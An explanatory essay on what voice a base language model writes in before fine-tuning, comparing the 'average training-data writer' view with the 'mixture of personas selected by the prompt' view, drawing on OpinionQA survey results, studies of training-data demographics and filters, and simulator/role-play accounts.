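# Whose voice a base language model speaks in before fine-tuning

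## What a base model is and what it means for it to have a voice

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in two phases. In pre-training, they train the model to predict how passages from a huge body of text continue. In post-training, they train it further to answer users well. A base model has been through pre-training only, so it can continue any text but has not been trained to be an assistant. A tuned model has been through both phases.

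Most people have only used tuned models, which answer in a steady, polite first person and call themselves AI. A base model has no such fixed speaker. Its training text came from novelists, lawyers, programmers, people arguing on forums and millions of others, and it has not been tuned to write as any one of them. Yet its output reads as though somebody wrote it. Who that somebody is matters to social scientists, some of whom use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and to anyone who wants to know how much of the base model remains in the assistant built from it.

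### Predicting text and producing it

Language models handle text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. At each position in a training passage the model receives everything up to that point and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "The study found that", to borrow an illustration from Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The training procedure then looks up the token that really came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that this token becomes slightly more probable. Over a whole passage it works to reduce the sum

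L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. On average the sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people continue such passages. Nothing in it rewards truth, helpfulness or good manners.

Modern models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on post-training. Few developers publish what those tokens are. One open collection, Dolma, holds three trillion, and Barolo reports that 85.3% of it came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. So if a base model has anyone's voice, the obvious candidates are the people who write on the web.

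To get text from the model, a user supplies an opening passage, called the prompt. Software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage, and repeats, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a lower one makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely tokens less likely, and a higher one does the reverse. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce different text on each run. A single passage is therefore weak evidence about a base model's voice, and claims about that voice must rest on many samples or on the probabilities themselves.

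### The same prompt, continued and answered

Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to two models. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues it as a list of office-holders, writing "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then going on to John McCain, senator for Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model made from that base, writes "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. Both name the right president, but only the tuned model responds as if someone had asked a question.

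The gap can be wider with instructions. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reports an example from Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment research. If a user asked the base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were "text on a random webpage". A base model may also follow a question with more questions, because questions in its training data often come one after another, as Šekrst points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026).

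Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training, this time on example conversations with good answers. Preference training comes next. People, or other models, compare two answers to the same prompt, and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict these preferences and scores the answers. The language model then trains to maximise

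E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a reference copy from before this stage, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the two have moved apart. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to what it was. Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The example conversations are tiny in volume beside the pre-training text: for OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released its intermediate stages, Šekrst estimates about 0.65 billion tokens of them, against four trillion.

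A model takes in a single string of tokens, so a conversation has to be formatted as one using a chat template. The template is a set of fixed markers that show where the background instructions, the user's turns and the assistant's turns begin and end. The input ends just after the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there until it produces an end marker. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that usually only the assistant's turns count towards the loss during supervised fine-tuning, so the model is trained to write replies but not the user's turns.

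A tuned model is therefore still continuing text, and the text is one character's lines. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls this character the Assistant and uses "AI assistant" for the whole system that people use. A base model can write the Assistant's lines too, but unlike a tuned model, it needs a prompt that establishes the setting. An early method described in the paper placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

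### Opinions, style and self-description

"Voice" can mean the opinions a model gives, the style it writes in, or the way it describes itself. Researchers measure these separately.

Researchers usually use public surveys to measure the opinions a model expresses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. They gave each question to a model and recorded the probability that its next token would be A, B, C or D. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to one and compared the resulting opinion distribution with the shares of real respondents who chose each answer. Their score gives partial credit for near misses. If every respondent picks the first of four ordered options, a model with all its probability on the second is one step out of a possible three away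 and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, while a model with all its probability on the fourth scores 0. The researchers do not regard the models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people who helped make them.

The probabilities a model gives to answer letters can depend on which option comes first or which letter it carries. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoid this problem by showing the model no options. They prompt a base model with the start of an interview transcript, which stops where the participant's reply should begin. They sample 100 replies to each question, and a second language model sorts them into Pew's answer categories. This second model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a test sample, and it could place only about 80 to 87% of the base models' replies. The tuned models also needed a different prompt, an instruction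 to simulate a survey participant, so comparing the two kinds of model partly means comparing their prompts.

Features of style are easier to count. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) tracks 24 of them in the output of 13 models, including base models, and reports how far each departs from its rate in reference text. All 13 models overused sentences that open with "However", by 332% on average, and seven overused "delve into" by more than 1,000%. These counts show a model's habits, but not whether it can drop them and write in the style of the text it is given. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) test that in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* by having models continue human texts and placing the results on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative a passage is. The human texts come from English and Czech collections, described in *AI Brown and AI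 Koditex* (2025), that cover many genres, so a model can do well on news and badly on fiction.

Studying how a base model describes itself takes more contrived methods, because nothing makes it treat "you" in a prompt as referring to itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, start a sentence with words such as "My job is to" and let the model finish it. Šekrst put ten questions about inner life to OLMo 2 in five framings, took 25 continuations of each, and counted how many contained a first-person statement about being an AI. The share was 1.8% for the base model and 31.1% after supervised fine-tuning. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, and the questions all concerned topics like consciousness, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary conversation.

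Even a tuned model's self-description depends heavily on the request. The finished OLMo 2 assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies, mostly in stock phrases about AI language models. When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of the 25 entries described a human day, with river walks and birdsong.

All three measurements rely on the notion of a persona, meaning the traits, opinions and style that stay constant across what one speaker writes, as the model represents them. A model's default voice is the persona, or mix of personas, in its text when the prompt reveals little about the writer. Every prompt still reveals something. A multiple-choice question looks like part of an exam or a poll, and an interview transcript implies a person who agreed to an interview. Even with nearly empty prompts, models favor certain subjects. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think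 When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models minimal prompts without a topic and found marked preferences in each model family: OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, Llama leaned towards literary writing, and DeepSeek often produced religious text. A default voice is therefore specific to a model and a kind of prompt.

### An average writer and a mixture of writers

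A model trained on many people's writing could write as the average of those people or as a mixture of them. Suppose a model is trained on letters about a town's planned road, half strongly in favor and half strongly against, and is then asked for a hundred new ones. If it writes as the average of the townspeople, all hundred letters are lukewarm and grant that both sides have a point. If it writes as a mixture, about fifty letters are enthusiastic, about fifty are furious, and hardly any are lukewarm. Both sets average 3 on a 1-to-5 scale of support, but the first comes from a single speaker with middling views who may resemble nobody in the town, while each letter in the second comes from a different speaker who could plausibly live there. The same applies to style. An average of a contract and a teenager's text messages would be prose that no one writes, whereas a mixture produces a contract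 on one run and text messages on the next.

One letter isn't enough to tell which kind of model wrote it, and even a hundred can mislead. If 60% of the town favours the road, a model at a very low temperature may write a supporter's letter every time. This looks like a single speaker, but it is the most common type of townsperson, not the average one, and opponents' letters reappear at a higher temperature. Varied letters can mislead too. A model that answered every question by coin toss would also split fifty-fifty on the road, without imitating any townspeople. In a real mixture, the answers within a letter are consistent, so a writer who loathes the road in the first paragraph still opposes it in the third and probably complains about the cost.

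*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) sampled fifty completions for each of eight vague prompts and recorded the topic of each completion. The base model's topics were more varied than the tuned model's in every domain. A mixture of writers would produce this result, but a single writer with wide interests might too, so later arguments rely more on opinions than on topics.

### Four answers, and a question about post-training

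The simplest answer to whose voice a base model has is the average-contributor prior, which holds that the model leans towards the typical writer of its training text unless the prompt directs it otherwise. Marks and colleagues, like several earlier writers, hold instead that the model can write as a great many people and the prompt chooses among them. Sceptics say the voice is nobody's, because a model's survey answers may depend more on the layout of the question than on any point of view. The newest answer, which applies only to recent models, is that the voice is partly an assistant's, because their training text includes the output of earlier chatbots. Some of these answers can be true together. A mixture of writers might include a few assistants, and a model might have a typical web writer's style without having anyone's opinions.

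Post-training might remove the base model's earlier voice or voices, so that no prompt brings them back, or it might only make them improbable. Lu and colleagues favour the second view, concluding that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant. Lambert raises a similar question about abilities, asking whether large-scale reinforcement learning draws out what the base model could already do or teaches it something new. Ordinary use of a tuned model cannot show whether a voice is gone or only rare, because a few hundred samples are unlikely to include a voice that appears once in a million, so researchers change the conditions. When Šekrst removed the chat template from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and gave it plain text, the share of continuations in which it spoke of itself as an AI fell from 31.1% to 7.1%, most of the way back to the base model's 1.8%.

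## The view that it speaks as the average writer of its training text

Training pushes a base model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, so if a prompt gives no clue to the writer, the best continuation is the one that writers in general would most often produce. Suppose 70% of the passages that discuss a tax oppose it. The model should then oppose the tax in about 70% of the passages it begins on the subject, and it should nearly always express a view that nearly all contributors share. This reasoning, which underlies the average-contributor prior, assumes only that the model predicts well.

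The average is taken over words, though, so people who write more count for more. Someone who has posted ten thousand comments counts ten thousand times as much as someone who has posted one of the same length, and people who never write online don't count at all. Duplicated text counts each time it appears, unless the developer removes the copies. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, over half the documents in common training collections have at least one duplicate. The typical contributor may therefore be quite unlike the typical person. If the view is right, a base model's default voice will differ from the public's in the same ways.

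### Who wrote the text

The largest imbalance is between languages. C4 is a widely used selection of English pages from Common Crawl, and its multilingual version, mC4, covers 101 languages. *Reflections and New Directions* reports that mC4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. Within English, C4 is heavily weighted towards Wikipedia, patents and American news sites, and most of its documents date from after 2011.

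*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions of web images, most of them from Common Crawl. It found that English captions over-represent the United States, Britain and Canada and under-represent African and South American countries. Japan ranked first in Japanese captions. A prompt's language therefore makes it far likelier that the writer is from some countries than others, even if the prompt contains no other information about the writer.

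Few web pages state who wrote them, so Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "About" page, where site owners describe themselves. About 7.7 million of the owners were organisations, such as businesses and clubs, and 2.6 million were individuals. Among the individuals who named a role, the largest group worked in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. The researchers could assign a country to 63% of the sites, and most of those belonged to the United States or Britain, with India, Canada and Australia next. They left out race and gender, which "About" pages seldom mention. Their method also misses most people who write only on forums and social media, where much online debate takes place.

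*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on the people behind a few sources that developers have long treated as better than the rest of the web. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but a small number of people write most of it, and few of them are women or rural residents. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in the English edition are US presidents. For GPT-2, OpenAI gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to and given at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men, 59% were between 18 and 29, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 43% to 19%. Reddit users chose the pages, but professional journalists wrote many of them. In an open copy of the collection, 1% of the sites supply 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* supply the most.

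The influence of these favored sources depends on their size. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) lists 4.3 billion tokens for a recent copy of Wikipedia, 156 billion for C4 and 600 billion for RefinedWeb, the last two being collections of filtered web pages. Ordinary websites therefore outweigh Wikipedia unless a developer shows it to the model many times. But the favored sources also influence the model indirectly, because developers use them to decide which ordinary websites to keep.

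### What quality filters do to the mix

Much of Common Crawl is boilerplate, code, pornography or abuse, so developers use quality filters, which score each page and remove low-scoring pages or make them rarer. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier trained to distinguish random web pages from Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages. The more closely a page resembled those sources, the more likely OpenAI was to keep it.

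Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They used each school's ZIP code to match its articles with census data. Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban places scored higher. Each effect was modest. A one-percentage-point rise in a school's average score went with a 17-point rise in the share of local adults with a degree, or a doubling of home values. Together the demographic factors explained about 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

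An article's topic mattered more. Among opinion pieces, one devoted entirely to Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and one about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, so this kind of filter makes personal address rarer in the model's training text. The filter favors writing that sounds like a newspaper, but accuracy had little effect on the scores. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets did equally well.

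Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on their websites, including a copy of GPT-3's, and checked which pages scored in the top and bottom tenths for each filter. A filter that ignored occupation would put about 10% of every occupation's pages in each tenth. The GPT-3 filter put 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. A filter based only on Reddit-linked pages put 43% of game developers' pages in the top tenth. Filters meant only to detect English also affected social groups unequally. One removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because it misread product and place names and partly because some pages do mix languages.

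Nearly all ten filters gave better scores to sites run by individuals than to sites run by organisations, even among sites on the same topic. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. The same kind of filter can therefore penalise the word "I" in a school newspaper and still score a personal blog above an online shop. Filtering also affects dialect. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language was better represented in C4 before filtering than after it.

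If the writers who pass these filters set the default voice, a base model should have the opinions of an educated, urban and fairly well-off American, but the best-known test of a base model's opinions produced a different result.

### How OpinionQA compares a model with the public

Santurkar and colleagues compiled OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on subjects such as guns, privacy, family life and trust in science. Between about 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each poll. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, lends tablets to households without internet access, and weights the answers to correct for who responds. Because Pew also records respondents' backgrounds, the researchers could work out how each of 60 groups had answered, such as Mormons and people with incomes above $100,000.

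The researchers tested nine models, all now several generations old. Four were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The other five were tuned models: AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta and OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The companies disclosed little about how they trained the models, and the researchers warn that even j1-grande may have had some tuning.

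Each prompt consisted of a question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:". The researchers obtained the natural logarithm of each answer letter's probability. One question asks how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, with options from A ("A great deal") to D ("Not at all"). When the prompt cast text-davinci-003 as a Democrat, the values were −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B, −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. Raising *e* to each of these powers gives about 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers close to zero. Dividing each by their sum gives an opinion distribution of 55% on A, 45% on B and almost nothing on C or D. The researchers handled the fifth option, "Refused", separately because it has no place on this scale.

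This procedure ignores any probability the model gives to tokens other than the answer letters. The letters' combined probability varied considerably between models and was notably higher for the tuned ones. It was at least 30% on average, which the researchers considered enough. The opinion distribution for the base models may therefore describe only part of what they would have written next.

The researchers' partial-credit score, for two opinion distributions D₁ and D₂ over a set of questions Q, is

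A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)],

where the sum runs over the questions q in Q and N is the number of options, leaving out "Refused". WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other. Moving a share of probability by one option costs that share, and moving it by two options costs twice as much. Dividing by N − 1, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

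The model's answer to the gun question, 55/45/0/0, can be compared with that of an invented group whose members answered 60/25/10/5. The model has 20 points too many on B. Moving 5 of them to A adds 0.05 to the distance, moving 10 to C adds 0.10, and moving the last 5 to D, two options away, adds 0.10. The distance is therefore 0.25, and the score is 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.92, even though the model gives no weight to C or D, which 15% of the group chose. High scores are easy to get on this scale, so much of the argument depends on small differences between them.

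### Which Americans the models resembled

Even the least typical of the 60 groups was closer to the American public's overall distribution than any model was. For most models, the gap from the public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

Base models from different companies had a similar pattern of scores across individual groups. Santurkar and colleagues describe these models as closest to moderates, Protestants, Roman Catholics and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberals, the well educated and people with high incomes. The table below shows some of these results for one base model and one tuned model from each company.

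| Group | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.827 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Conservative | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
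| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Roman Catholic | 0.812 | 0.806 | 0.792 | 0.701 |
| Agnostic | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.767 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.791 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The differences between groups are small. For davinci, the scores of the poorest and richest groups differ by only 0.024, although the difference runs in the same direction in all four base models. The religious result is less distinctive than the description suggests, because people who described their religion as "nothing in particular" matched the base models about as well as Protestants and Catholics did. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the company's base models and still best matched moderates and people with low incomes.

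Calling text-davinci-003 "closest to liberals" can also mislead. Liberals are the ideological group it matches best, at 0.721, but davinci matches them better, at 0.774, and text-davinci-003 scores lower than davinci for every group in the table. The main reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option, while real groups are divided. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than any large group of Democrats would give him.

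The researchers checked this by adjusting each group's distribution of answers until nearly all of it fell on the group's most popular answer. The answers from text-davinci-003 were close to these exaggerated distributions for liberals and moderates. The model reproduced the majority opinion in those groups but not the disagreement within them. A study that compared only the most popular answers would have concluded that the model represented Democrats well.

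The base models gave the "Refused" option between 13% and 21% of their probability, although only about 1.5% of respondents refuse to answer. No pool of web writers would account for that gap, and it gives some support to the objection that such answers depend more on the format of the question than on anyone's views.

Santurkar and colleagues tested some effects of format by shuffling the order of the options and, separately, by adding instructions or an example question to the prompt. The scores changed slightly, but the models' ranking stayed roughly the same, and they still resembled the same groups. With shuffled options, davinci was still closer to people with incomes under $30,000 (0.811) than to those with incomes of $100,000 or more (0.790).

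### Asking for a group's opinions, and changing the topic

If a base model only leans towards a typical writer, information about the writer should be able to shift its answers. The researchers tested this with demographic prompting, using 22 groups and 500 questions on which the groups often disagree. They tried three prompts for each group. One began with an earlier survey question and its answer, such as the letter for "Democrat". Another began with a short self-description, and the third told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group. For each question, they kept whichever prompt came closest to the group's real answers, which usually makes the match look closer than it would with a single prompt.

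Even so, the gains were modest. Every model except ada moved closer to the groups, but in most cases all groups gained by a similar amount, so those that had scored highest before stayed ahead. After prompting, davinci scored 0.873 for people with incomes under $30,000 and 0.841 for those with $100,000 or more. This part of the study most favors the average-contributor prior, because a label in the prompt shifted the default voice without replacing it, as one would expect if the model gives heavy weight to its typical writers. But a label gives little information about a person, and a fuller description might have shifted the voice further.

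A model's default answers also reveal little about the range of views it can express when prompted. When prompted to answer as liberals, davinci scored 0.828. The tuned text-davinci-002 scored 0.824 and text-davinci-003 only 0.773, although both leaned towards liberals without that prompt.

The last test measured consistency across topics. If a model always answered as one typical writer would, it should resemble the same groups on every topic. For each trait, such as income or religion, the researchers found the group that the model matched best overall. They then calculated the share of topics on which that group was also the closest match, and averaged these shares over traits. A score of 1 would mean that the closest group never changes. If the closest group varied at random, the score would be roughly a quarter, because each trait has between two and twelve groups.

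The base models scored between 0.56 and 0.62 for consistency, while OpenAI's tuned models ranged from 0.39 for text-ada-001 to 0.58 for text-davinci-003. These scores support the paper's main text, which counts the base models and text-davinci-003 among the most consistent. But the caption of the chart that breaks the result down by topic reports inconsistencies "especially for base LMs". The two statements may concern different things, since the chart covers only ideology, education and income, while the scores average over more traits.

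The group whose views were closest to the model's changed on about four topics in ten, which gives a consistency score of about 0.6. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, for example, gave liberal answers on most subjects, but their answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues call the result a patchwork and point out that individuals hold mixed opinions too. The study gives no consistency score for real respondents, so we can't tell whether 0.6 is low for a person. The result is still evidence against treating the typical writer as, say, a poor moderate Catholic whose views the model repeats on every subject.

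### Whether the web explains the result

Santurkar and colleagues suggest that shared training data is the cause for the base models. Both companies trained on snapshots of the internet, so their models may imitate similar pools of writers. For OpenAI's tuned models, the researchers point to the people who wrote and rated example answers. In its report on InstructGPT, an early set of tuned models, OpenAI described these workers as mostly young, mostly Southeast Asian or White, and mostly people with college degrees. Almost none were over 65. The workers resemble the groups the tuned models matched best, but the researchers do not conclude that the models picked up the workers' opinions, because OpenAI had not made public the data and workers behind its commercial models.

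Neither explanation was tested. Shared data, whatever it contained, could explain why the base models resemble one another, but not why they resemble poorer and less educated Americans in particular. To show that the data caused that resemblance, someone would have to measure the opinions in the training text, or train two models on text by different people and compare them. The explanation about workers is also incomplete. AI21's model barely changed with tuning, so tuning doesn't always cause such a shift. And the base models matched people over 65 less closely than younger adults before any worker had rated an answer.

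A harder problem for this view is that davinci's answers were closest to those of people who had not finished high school. The writers whom Gururangan and colleagues describe are disproportionately educated, urban and well off, and GPT-3's filter favored more of the same. If davinci spoke as the average of these writers, its answers should have been closest to those of graduates with high incomes. A defender of the average-contributor prior could reply that most of the web comes from shops, hobbyists and commenters, and that journalists and Wikipedia editors are a minority even after filtering. That is possible, but *AboutMe* contains no information on website owners' incomes or schooling that would confirm it. The match with poorer groups may instead come from how the model spreads probability over the answer letters, in which case it is little evidence about any writers.

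Later studies measured the political leaning of the training text directly. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Dolma 3 (the main training collection of OLMo 3), 2.3 to 1 in RefinedWeb, and 2.6 to 1 in the Pile (an older collection). In validation tests, the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

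The researchers then compared documents and models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For the documents, they subtracted the number opposing a policy from the number supporting it and divided by the total. An issue with 60 supporting and 40 opposing documents would score 0.2. For the models, they took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, worded each in six ways, combined these with twelve sets of instructions, and sampled every version 30 times. They also converted the resulting 2,160 answers per statement into a score between −1 and 1. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88, and the relationship was already present in most of the base models.

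This is the best direct evidence for the view because it compares the models' opinions with those in their training text, but it is a correlation across eight issues. The positions in the three families' training collections were very similar on those issues, so a model's answers would probably correlate almost as well with a collection it was not trained on. A score near 0.2 could also come from either a single speaker with mild views or a mixture of speakers who disagree.

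Under the average-contributor prior, a model should share the opinions of the typical contributor to its training text, even where the typical citizen disagrees. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with both public opinion and training data on 32 US Supreme Court cases. Public opinion came from a survey that asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. To measure the leanings of the training data, the researchers searched five training collections for documents that mentioned a case or its subject, and had a language model rate how far each document supported the court's decision. The models' answers followed the documents' leanings and had no strong relationship with public opinion.

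That is what the prior predicts, though the evidence is indirect. All eight models were tuned, and the researchers had the exact training data for only two of them. They cite earlier work suggesting that tuning shifts political leanings relatively little, but the OpenAI models in OpinionQA give some reason to doubt that assumption.

Base models seem to resemble different demographic groups on different tasks, which makes it hard to describe them as one average writer. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared models with human annotators, people who label data for researchers, and gave the models no demographic profile to imitate. All the base models matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian ones, and they were generally closest to the oldest group. In OpinionQA, which used opinion-poll questions, base models matched the over-65s worst of any age group, and davinci was slightly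 closer to Black respondents (0.796) than to White ones (0.784). The two studies used different models and tasks, and the racial gaps in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* shrank when the analysis allowed for the unequal numbers of annotators in each group.

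## The view that it can write as many people and the prompt chooses which

A base model may resemble different groups on different tasks because it has no single writer to imitate. If it can write as many different people and the prompt chooses which, the typical contributor is at most one of them.

### Authors, roles and characters

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues for this view from the structure of the training text. The web is full of contradictions, but each page usually comes from somebody with particular beliefs and is mostly consistent. A model can therefore predict a page better if it uses the opening to infer what the author believes. For example, a page might begin "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so knowing what else such a person would believe helps much more in predicting the rest of the sentence than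 knowing what most people think about rutabagas.

Andreas claims that models sometimes form a rough internal representation of an author's beliefs and aims, and that this representation affects the text they produce. A model has no particular set of beliefs before the text starts. Each new token, including those the model itself produces, narrows the range of likely authors.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to someone playing a role. Unlike an actor, who knows the part before the play begins, a language model has only a probability distribution over the characters who would fit the text so far, and this distribution narrows as the text grows. They borrow the terms "simulator" and "simulacra" from the pseudonymous writer janus. The simulator is the base model together with its sampling procedure, and the simulacra are the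 characters in the text it produces. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none. Similarly, the same laws of physics govern students who pass an exam and students who fail it, but we don't attribute either student's knowledge to those laws.

The game of twenty questions illustrates the idea. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of characters: several remain possible until the text rules them out, and a second run can produce a different one. They conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice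 of the base LLM".

They take no position on whether anything inside the model corresponds to these characters, whereas Andreas expects that something does. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the general approach the simulators framework and report growing recognition that it underplays personas. Newer accounts, such as the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, give more weight to the persona that post-training makes the default.

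### The mixture formula

The view has a simple mathematical form:

P(text | context) = Σ P(w | context) × P(text | w, context),

where the sum runs over possible writers w. The first factor is the probability that w is the writer, given everything in the context. The second is the probability that w would continue with this text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use an integral instead of a sum, because they count a speaker's passing state, such as a mood or a goal, as well as the speaker's identity. They call a model that fits this description a persona mixture model, and they regard base models as the nearest existing thing to one.

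Suppose a model writes an interview in which a townsperson answers a series of questions about a planned road, all worded so that "yes" supports the road. Of the possible townspeople, 80% are type A, who answer yes 90% of the time, and 20% are type B, who answer yes 10% of the time. The first answer is yes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Type A is much more likely to say yes, so one yes raises the probability that the townsperson is type A from 0.80 to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. The next answer is then yes with probability 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.88. If the model instead wrote as a single average townsperson, who answers yes 74% of the time, the probability of a second yes would still be 0.74.

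| Event | Mixture of A and B | Single average writer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to the first question | 74% | 74% |
| Yes to the second, after a yes | 88% | 74% |
| Yes to the second, after a no | 35% | 74% |
| Yes to three questions in a row | 58% | 41% |
| No to three questions in a row | 15% | 2% |

The prompt can shift the mixture before the first answer. Suppose it contains a phrase that type B is nine times as likely to use as type A. The odds on A drop from 4:1 to 4:9, so the probability of A falls to about 31%, and the probability that the first answer is yes falls from 74% to about 35%. The table gives the same figure for a yes after a no, because earlier answers shift the mixture in the same way as the prompt, and a no is also nine times as likely from B as from A.

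Both models answer yes to the first question equally often. A survey that puts each question in a separate prompt, as OpinionQA did for its main results, therefore can't distinguish them. A useful test has to measure how answers within one text correlate, or how much a cue changes them.

The formula can fit any set of probabilities if we are free to invent writers, so the view makes predictions only if writers have stable traits that affect many of their answers. A model that tends to copy its last answer can also seem consistent, because it will answer yes more often after a yes, without representing any writer. Reversing some of the questions would help tell the two apart, since a supporter who answers yes to building the road should answer no to leaving the fields as they are.

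### Consistency within one text

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both. Each article contained ten statements by one author and no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles and sampled new ones from it. Of these, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third, which is close to the true shares. A model that averaged the authors would have mixed the two sets of statements in nearly every article.

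A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the model produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

This shows that next-token training can produce a mixture, but the invented authors are much simpler than people. Product reviews are a little closer to ordinary writing, since reviewers disagree with one another while each review is mostly coherent. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The activity of one unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favorable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the model write favorable or unfavorable reviews.

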